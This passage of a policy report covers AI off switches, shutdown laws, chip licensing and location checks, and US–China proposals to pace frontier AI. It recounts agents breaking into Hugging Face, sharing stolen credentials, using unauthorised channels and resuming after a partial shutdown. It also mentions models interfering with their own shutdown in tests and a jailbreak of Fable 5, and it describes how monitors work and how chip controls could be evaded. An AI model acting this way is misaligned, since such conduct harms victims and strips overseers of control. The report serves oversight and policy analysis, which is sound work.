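| One session | The user, the user's employer or the company hosting the model | All other sessions, and any program the agent has already started elsewhere |
| An agent's credentials | Whoever issued them | The agent, with any access it still has |
| A company's account | The host | The model for every other customer |
| The model on its owner's service | The owner | Copies in other people's hands |
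| A data centre | Its operator | Copies in other data centres |

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let an agent into a database or an email account. Cancelling them stops the agent from acting and doesn't disturb anyone else's work. But an operator can cancel only the keys it issued. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face users' keys on the open internet and shared them with each other, and OpenAI could not have cancelled those keys.

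Commercial products already handle smaller-scale shutdowns. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which Axios says can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. In tests, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown. Salesforce says its shutdown order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the company's claim about its own product.

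Cutting the power to a data centre is the least selective way to stop a dangerous agent. It also stops every other customer's work, perhaps including a hospital's, and the model may keep running elsewhere, since a large developer normally serves the same model from several sites.

These steps pause a model without destroying its weights, so the operator can load them again when the power comes back. Keeping the weights is usually desirable because investigators want to examine the model. OpenAI, for example, quarantined the weights of the internal model that led the July attack.

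### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced a new stopping procedure on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Monitoring software checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If they find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff in safety, security and research. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

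The new rule's main improvement is to make stopping the default when an engineer is unsure about an alarm. Ordinarily, the engineer would have to make a case for stopping an expensive run, possibly to a manager who wants the results.

Half an hour is still a long time for an agent. OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue the alarm after its monitors detect something, so a model could keep working for an hour before anyone had to pause it. The company's end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

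Automatic shutdown would remove the delay, but it would also stop work for false alarms. That is tolerable in training, because developers regularly save a copy of the weights and can restart from the last one. An unexplained stop would be much harder to cope with for an airline that had built its booking system on the model. So far the rule mostly applies to OpenAI's own training and testing. It covers any such work in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, and all tool use by the stronger Astra models. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

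This is a company policy that OpenAI can change, and outsiders can do little to check how well it works. On 2 September OpenAI told two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that it was building automated shutdown, but it declined to give them the logs of the July attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

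At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government cited national security. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which Anthropic released the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for all its customers.

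An order about foreigners also cut off Americans, probably because Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the episode, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The company said that the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic was defending its own product, so it had an interest in making the fault sound small.

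The episode shows that the US government can already get a model withdrawn, at least when an American company runs it on machines the company controls. One letter was enough to remove a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In July, Roll Call (2026) described the block as temporary.

But the order used the government's power over exports to restrict who could use the models. A company able to check citizenship could have kept serving Americans. American staff at Anthropic could presumably have kept running both models on the company's own computers. The same order would not have stopped the July attack, in which the agents were working inside OpenAI and there was no foreign user to cut off.

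Anthropic complied but objected to the method. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence. The company's history with the administration makes that process more important. Earlier in the year, Financial Express recounts, the government had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company". Anthropic's statement does not suggest that the June order was a punishment, but when an order has no published reasons, people have little way to tell whether it was meant for safety or retaliation. In September Trump claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things, and he may have been referring to this order.

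### Shutdown duties in law

California nearly adopted a shutdown duty in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to have a way to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training any model that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million. The shutdown would have covered the training run and any copies the developer controlled. The bill would not have let officials order a shutdown in an emergency without going to court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

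The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a federal emergency power to restrict or shut down AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but the response would have to be proportionate. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures that could be used earlier, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an older version.

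A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request to the Secretary would not suspend the order. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and the government would check compliance through audits or inspections.

The bill sets a high bar for some triggers but not others. A model's unintended action counts as an incident if it kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. But it also counts as an incident if a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that would include a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, which is a common and mostly harmless fault. The Secretary would have wide discretion over which of these cases to treat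 as an emergency. *An ‘AI Kill Switch Act,’ engaged* (Nusca, 2026) lists concealed capabilities and evasion of shutdown orders among the other grounds.

Rep. Ted Lieu has used the recent attacks to argue for passing the bill this year, saying that advanced closed-weight models "are already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Yet the bill might not have applied to the worst of these attacks, the one on Hugging Face. It covers technology that a company makes available to others and that brings in at least $500 million a year, whereas the model that led the attack was for OpenAI's internal use only. The bill also excludes incidents that occur in "structured testing", and the attack grew out of a test. The government could reply that breaking into another company's servers is no longer part of a test, and that the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

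The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, which may explain the poor fit. Congress could fix this by covering any model above the bill's cost threshold, whether or not it has been released. California's bill would have fit better because its duty began before training.

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory kill switch would itself be a security risk, because an attacker who gained control of it could turn off AI systems that electric utilities and airports had come to rely on. This objection would be strong against a single switch in Washington connected to every data centre, but it is weaker against the Lieu–Moran bill, under which the Secretary orders a company to act and the company uses controls that it mostly needs anyway to run its service.

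The European Union already has a comparable power. The Next Web reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the EU market, or to withdraw or recall the model. The American bill was still in committee in early September. The European rules may have the same gap, because OpenAI never placed the internal model on the market.

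China's generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, require companies to stop generating illegal content when they find it. If a company refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. The rules cover services offered to the public in China but exempt research that stays inside a laboratory. So Beijing too has a stronger legal basis for stopping a chatbot than for stopping an experiment, although few Chinese companies would refuse a direct request from the government.

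### Open-weight models have no central switch

All these laws depend on someone controlling the model. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can refuse all requests at once, as Anthropic did in June. Once a developer has published the weights, it can delete the download page but not the copies people have already downloaded, and each person with a copy can shut down only that copy.

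A model's size limits who can run a copy, but not by much. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 13 of the chips could hold a one-terabyte model, and a university or medium-sized company can rent that many. Compressing the weights reduces the number of chips needed. A government could order the large cloud companies in its territory to stop running a model, which would remove many copies but not those on private machines or in other countries. Some researchers want to put the switch in the chips instead, since every copy has to run on hardware.

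An executive quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* argues that a kill switch assumes a central point of control "that AI deployment does not have". This is true of published or stolen weights, but Anthropic did have a central point of control in June.

This is especially awkward for a US–China agreement because DeepSeek and several other leading Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their models. American companies also publish weights, as OpenAI did for two models in August 2025, but the strongest American models are mostly closed. Suppose a published Chinese model turned out to be capable of shutting down hospital networks. Even if Beijing kept a promise to do everything in its power, the model would still be running in dozens of countries, including the United States. The Lieu–Moran bill would not help much, because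 it covers companies that host a model for others and earn $500 million a year from it. It would not cover a small American firm running the Chinese model, or anyone using it only for personal or academic purposes. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider how companies release their weights when updating these definitions, so a later rule could be broader.

The problem is likely to become more pressing soon. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to become about as capable as the models in the July attack. This forecast is plausible because distillation and cheaper chips have repeatedly helped followers catch up, though OpenAI sells closed models and benefits if people think open ones are dangerous.

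The June cutoff of Fable 5 probably made open-weight models more popular abroad. A bank in Brazil that had built its software on Fable 5 lost access overnight because of a decision in Washington, and nobody told the bank why. No government could cut the bank off from a downloaded Chinese model, which protects customers but worries people who want a kill switch.

### What a US–China agreement could improve

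A kill switch is useful only if someone notices the danger in time, someone has the authority to act, the switch works on every copy of the model, and whoever controls it is willing to accept the consequences of using it. A US–China agreement could help with all four, but far more with some than with others.

It could help most with noticing when to use an off switch. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the security team closed some of the agents' routes and rebuilt the affected system. The people leading that work did not understand what the agents had been doing, so they let testing resume, and by 8 July the agents were back online. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after an alert on 19 July. It had an off switch throughout those seven weeks but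 did not understand that it should use it.

Hugging Face, however, had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. An attack's victim may well notice it before the model's owner does, and the planned incident channel could carry the victim's warning across a border. The domestic reporting duties that Triolo wants would also matter, since The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity about the July attack. The Lieu–Moran bill would give companies 15 days to report, which is too long for a Chinese hospital trying to find out what is in its network.

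Each country's own law mainly determines who has the authority to order a model shut down. On the day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, a White House official said that Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Officials there may have had no clear legal power to do more. An agreement could commit each government to naming an official who can order a company to stop a model at any hour, whether or not the company has released it. Neither country would gain the power to shut down models in the other's laboratories, so this should be easier to accept than most proposals. A Chinese official calling about an attack would at least know that the person who answered had the authority to act.

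No agreement could bring back weights that a company has already published. The two countries could ask their cloud companies to stop running a dangerous model, but other governments would have to do the same, and private copies would survive, so the only reliable time to act is before publication. Bessent has said he wants the two sides to compare how they test models before release. They could then agree on a few capabilities that would rule out publishing a model's weights, such as breaking into hospital networks without human help. Chinese laboratories would lose more than American ones under such a rule, since they rely on open weights to win users abroad. But Beijing also has reason to want the rule, because anyone can use a published model to attack Chinese hospitals too.

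An agreement would do least to reduce the cost and delay of stopping. OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks after the July attack and said that its security work had brought great cost and delays. Two weeks would add about a sixth to an 87-day training run. The pause may also have come late. In July, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own policies were supposed to require a temporary halt to development.

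A short stop in a clear emergency is tolerable, and a company responsible for an attack on a hospital has good reasons to make one whatever its rivals do. Long stops are harder because slowing American companies risks giving China an advantage, as Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) notes. Each government could promise to halt its own companies in the same circumstances, which would make the decision easier for both. But an off switch gives a president no way to verify that a Chinese laboratory has stopped, which he would want to know before keeping an American one closed for a third month.

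## Off switches and location checks built into AI chips

Researchers have designed an off switch that would be built into the chip, but no American law requires one. Congress is closer to requiring a milder measure, a check on each chip's location. Even that idea has made Beijing suspicious of American chips.

### How an operating licence would work

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed that AI chips should need a licence to run, as some office software does. The scheme would work roughly like this:

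1. The manufacturer builds a security module into each chip. This is a small protected circuit that can prove which chip it belongs to.
2. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a licence for that one chip, with an expiry date. The issuer signs the licence using a secret number called a private key. The module can check the signature, but nobody without the key can forge it.
3. The module checks the licence and the chip's firmware (its built-in software). If both are valid and up to date, the chip runs.
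4. Before the licence expires, the owner asks for a new one. The issuer can refuse, for example because someone smuggled the chip or because the owner won't take part in a legally required check on its use.
5. If no new licence arrives, the module blocks the chip.

The owner can't get around the licence by disconnecting the chip from the internet, because it then runs out. But the module needs its own clock, or the owner could keep turning the date back.

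A shorter licence lets the issuer stop a chip sooner but makes the chip more vulnerable to failures at the issuer. Suppose each licence lasts 30 days and the owner renews it every week. The chip always has at least 23 days left, so a short failure of the issuer's computers wouldn't stop it. But the issuer would also need at least 23 days to stop a chip, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. A one-hour licence would work faster, but a two-hour failure at the issuer would then shut down every licensed chip in the world. Operating licences are therefore better suited to enforcing a lasting rule than to emergencies, where ending the program is quicker.

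CNAS intended its proposal for data-centre chips, and its first use for the licence was to enforce export controls. Much of the technology already exists. Similar mechanisms keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. It is harder to make the module withstand an owner determined to break it. CNAS estimated that leading companies could do this in 18 months to four years.

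CNAS left open whether the manufacturer or a regulator would sign the licences. The choice would make little difference to a Chinese data centre, because even if Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, held the signing key, Washington could order it to stop renewing Chinese licences, much as it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026.

### How signal delay gives away a chip's location

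A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with a signed proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

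$$d \le \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, and t is the time between sending the message and receiving the reply. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, which would lower the limit to about 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer to use because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

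The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, too far for a signal to make the round trip in 10 milliseconds. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid reply from a chip within that time, the chip can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes a version with several servers around the world, which narrows the chip's location to the area within range of all of them.

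The method is much weaker near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would need its reply in about 0.9 milliseconds, which leaves almost no allowance for delays from network equipment. Tim Fist, a former engineer, told Reuters that signal delay could locate a chip to the country level, according to TechSpot. That is enough for most smuggling cases, but not all.

A smuggler might leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer location checks on behalf of a chip in China. This would work only if he had extracted the chip's private key, so location checks, like operating licences, need a well-protected circuit. He could also keep the chip offline. The missing replies would be a good reason to send an inspector, but they wouldn't show where the chip had gone.

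The location check also does not show who is using the chip. A chip in Malaysia passes even if a Chinese company is renting it over the internet, a practice that the Commerce Department's remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. Two Republicans, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, introduced it in May 2025 to prevent smuggling. Grunewald says a shell company or distributor typically imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. Some shipments contain 10,000 chips, half the number needed for the hypothetical 87-day training run.

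The Senate bill would give exporters 180 days to add a location mechanism and require them to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up in the wrong place or someone had tampered with it, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, explains that the bill would also allow site inspections or sworn statements in place of signal-delay checks, but that signal-delay checks are the hardest to evade. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that these checks are also the cheapest option.

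The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*). It was still pending in early December. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Trump would find hard to veto, but a Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed in July (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser gave up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass. He runs The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, so his estimate may be optimistic.

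The act would make it possible to locate a chip but would not give anyone the power to turn it off. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor who has designed chips, wants to go further. He told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. He now plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting, which is close to the CNAS design.

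A Chinese buyer could reasonably worry that location checks would lead to further controls. The version that the House committee approved would also have the Commerce Department study other security methods, according to Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. An earlier text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), opens with the statement that American technology "should serve as the foundation for the global ecosystem of artificial intelligence". Beijing would not find that foundation appealing if Washington could later switch it off.

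### How the dispute reached the H20 and H200

In 2025, calls in Washington for location checks prompted China's top cybersecurity regulator to ask Nvidia whether its chips contained backdoors, hidden ways for the United States to bypass their security. Nvidia strongly denied it, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. The chip at issue in China that summer was the H20, a weaker processor whose export Trump had first blocked and then allowed. Beijing effectively halted H20 sales around August, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026).

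In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful. The rules that followed in January required independent testing in the United States and capped exports to China at half of what Nvidia sold to American customers. Washington also collected a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* reports that the Chinese government worried about hidden weaknesses because the chips had to cross American territory.

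Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200 chips at about $27,000 each, but in January Chinese customs told agents that the chips could not enter the country. In July a senior Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August.

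Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of H200s and related chips for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s, or about 4% of the original orders. On 17 November the company said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At the same price, those would be worth about $16 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales, so the company may not have counted most of them as sold.

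How far Beijing's fear of backdoors caused these events is unclear. Chinese officials gave no reason for the customs order, and they also want Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors, a goal that suspicion of American chips served. But American lawmakers had openly discussed both tracking chips and preventing them from starting, so a cautious Chinese official could see a risk without any secret evidence.

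### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia tried to reassure both governments for most of this dispute. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", which, if true, would have made tracking unnecessary. The company also said "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* in Tom's Hardware.

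By December 2025 Nvidia had built software called Fleet Intelligence, which uses signal delay to locate chips and also monitors their health and performance. Nvidia presented it as an optional update that customers could install themselves. An open, voluntary tracker is compatible with Nvidia's denial because of the word "secret", but a government can later make a voluntary tool compulsory.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026)). Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but the company had already built software that fits with it and makes the claim of infeasibility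 hard to believe.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, so that the Commerce Department could audit where their chips were. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Three days later Nvidia's Jensen Huang conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its technology (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)).

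Political pressure probably influenced the change more than engineering did. Federal prosecutors were investigating Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, over suspected smuggling, and Huang had lost his job for eleven days in November over the reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Nvidia was also selling very little to China by then, so it had less to lose by offending Beijing.

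### A mechanism that both governments could inspect

No American government would let its data centres depend on chips that stopped unless a Chinese ministry renewed their licences every month. Beijing has the same reason to reject a licence that Washington signs. Chips could still help with an agreement between the two countries, but only if neither could use them against the other. The result depends on what a chip needs before it will run:

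| What the chip needs | Who could stop China's chips | Weakness in an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's signature | Washington | Beijing would refuse it |
| Both governments' signatures | Either government | Each could shut down the other's industry |
| Either government's signature | Only both together | A cheat could renew its own licences |
| No signature, but the chip reports on its use | Nobody | Reports expose cheating without stopping it |
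| No signature, but the chip has a built-in limit | Nobody, below the limit | Both must trust that every chip has the limit |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes a technology that could provide both the reports and the limit. A "guarantee processor" on the same device as the AI chip would produce claims that others can verify about what the chip has done and what it will do. One claim might be that the chip spent March answering customers' questions and did no training, and another that it will not take part in a training run above an agreed size.

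Both governments could read the processor's design and software before anyone built it, and neither would need to see the other's models. CNAS similarly says that in its proposal, a protected part of the chip can report how much computation a training run used without revealing the data.

The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could load new rules as AI changes. It would make sense to require both governments to sign each new rule, so that either could block a change. If Washington refused to sign, the old rule would stay in force and China's chips would keep running. If every licence needed both signatures, however, either government could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign.

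An agreement on a chip's design would not prove that the factory had followed it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) traces the ways someone could compromise a chip between its design and its manufacture. It finds that no single countermeasure gives enough protection and recommends layering several.

Random sampling is one way inspectors could look for hidden flaws. If 1% of a large batch were flawed, a sample of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one flawed chip, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Taking those chips apart would destroy some $8 million of hardware at H200 prices, a small sum for two governments. Recognising the flaw is the hard part, because a few altered transistors among tens of billions are very difficult to see.

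### Chips already sold, and chips made in China

These designs do little about chips already in use. CNAS suggests that firmware updates could add an early version of the licence to exported chips, and Nvidia has considered extending its location software to older models. But someone with a smuggled chip has no reason to install either.

The usual reply is that old chips soon matter less. If the world's total computing power doubled every year, today's chips would make up about 6% of it after four years. This is reassuring if the aim is to keep anyone from reaching the frontier with unmonitored chips, but less so if the aim is to enforce a fixed ceiling on training, because the old chips could still train any model they can train now.

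China's own chips are a bigger difficulty, because an American switch would not work on a Huawei chip. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from a high of 95% to zero after Trump stopped H20 exports in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese processors had taken over the market by August 2026. Every proposal for a switch also gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, so the switch could cover few chips in China by the time anyone installed it.

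The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks could allow American companies to export more, because officials could approve sales that they would otherwise block for fear of smuggling. That is plausible for Malaysia or Thailand, but much less so for China, where the government has been turning chips away.

An agreement between the two countries would require Chinese factories to build the same mechanism and let Americans inspect it. CNAS noted in 2024 that the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips was in a small number of allied countries, so those countries could adopt a standard without Beijing's agreement. As Chinese chips improve, a standard that leaves China out will cover less of the computing power that matters.

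### Tampering and hacking

CNAS concedes that commercial security modules can't be relied on to stop a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip. A government with a good laboratory could open a chip and either read its private key or cut the circuit that stops the chip from running. Designers could slow such an attack by scattering thousands of small modules across the chip, each of which checks the licence independently.

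An agreement may not need tamper-proof chips if tampering can be detected. CNAS suggests an intermediate step in which any attempt to open a chip leaves a permanent mark. Someone who tampered with every chip in a 20,000-chip data centre would then have to hide 20,000 marked chips from inspectors. This works only if inspectors can visit, so it is little use against smugglers, who don't give them access.

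The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objects that compulsory location checks could give hackers new weaknesses to exploit in American chips. The Action Fund replies that chips already send out data about their temperature and power use, so adding a location reading would change little. That is a fair reply for software that only responds to a signal, but it is much less convincing for an operating licence, because a system that can stop chips is a far more attractive target.

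Someone who stole the signing key could issue free licences to smugglers but could not directly switch chips off. To stop chips, they would have to block renewals until the old licences expired, or trick the modules into accepting bad firmware. Bad firmware is the more serious danger, since it could disable many chips at once. Longer licences would give owners time to respond to a blocked renewal, and splitting the key among several offices would make it harder to steal.

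It matters a great deal whom the mechanism serves. In a later report, CNAS (2024) contrasts the security module in Apple's phones and laptops with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip designed by the US National Security Agency in the 1990s. Apple's module protects the owner from thieves and malicious software, while the Clipper chip gave the American government a way to read its users' messages. Outside researchers soon found a flaw in the Clipper chip, few people bought it, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

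## Proposals to slow frontier AI development together

A chip licence could enforce a limit on AI, but the parties must first agree on one. In the summer and autumn of 2026, leading figures in the American AI industry asked governments to prepare for a slowdown and then to begin one, with China taking part if possible. Trump and Xi both rejected the idea.

### What the employees and company heads proposed

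On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They used "automated AI development" to mean recursive self-improvement.

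The signers, who include workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, asked for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026). Reece (2026) quotes a sentence saying that society may need "the option to buy time". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI responded that AI progress might one day accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it.

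In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that governments have to lay the groundwork early, or they will be unable to coordinate when they need to and may turn to much worse methods. CNAS's estimate that tamper-resistant chips alone could take years to develop supports his argument, since a government that waited for an emergency would be far too late.

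Pachocki soon went further than the letter. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Alignment means getting a model to pursue what people intend and nothing else.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in frontier AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked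 computers.

He had seen little sense in earlier calls for a pause, such as one in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That estimate is his judgement, and other researchers might want ten years or none. He does not propose to halt training. His plan has three steps:

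1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments and reports incidents. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from their governments, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
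3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, with due attention to how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei describes several levels of agreement with China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists a ban on certain dangerous uses, tests of models for acute risks, a global standards body and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a limit on the overall rate of development would be much harder because the incentive to cheat could be enormous, and he considers a global pause unlikely.

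Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He now agreed with Amodei. He also appealed to Trump and Xi, telling Fortune that the two presidents could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they struck a deal on AI safety (Forlini, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). The heads of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also endorsed Amodei's plan.

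In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still wanted coordination with China, but alongside export controls, and he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objected that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful development can make the risks very small. If Mowshowitz is right, a year or two of more careful engineering might not be enough.

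### How Trump and Beijing answered

Trump responded within two days, posting on 14 September that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail needed. He also phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage and put him on speakerphone. Trump told the audience, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress." That week he called the growing concern about AI a "hoax". On the day of the Washington summit, he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). He had not changed his mind by the APEC summit in November.

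In one fair objection, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express cites an answer from the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation above two trillion dollars. A law that slowed every frontier company equally would cost it less than slowing down alone, and might protect it from newer rivals. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but these incentives are a good reason to have outsiders check his claims.

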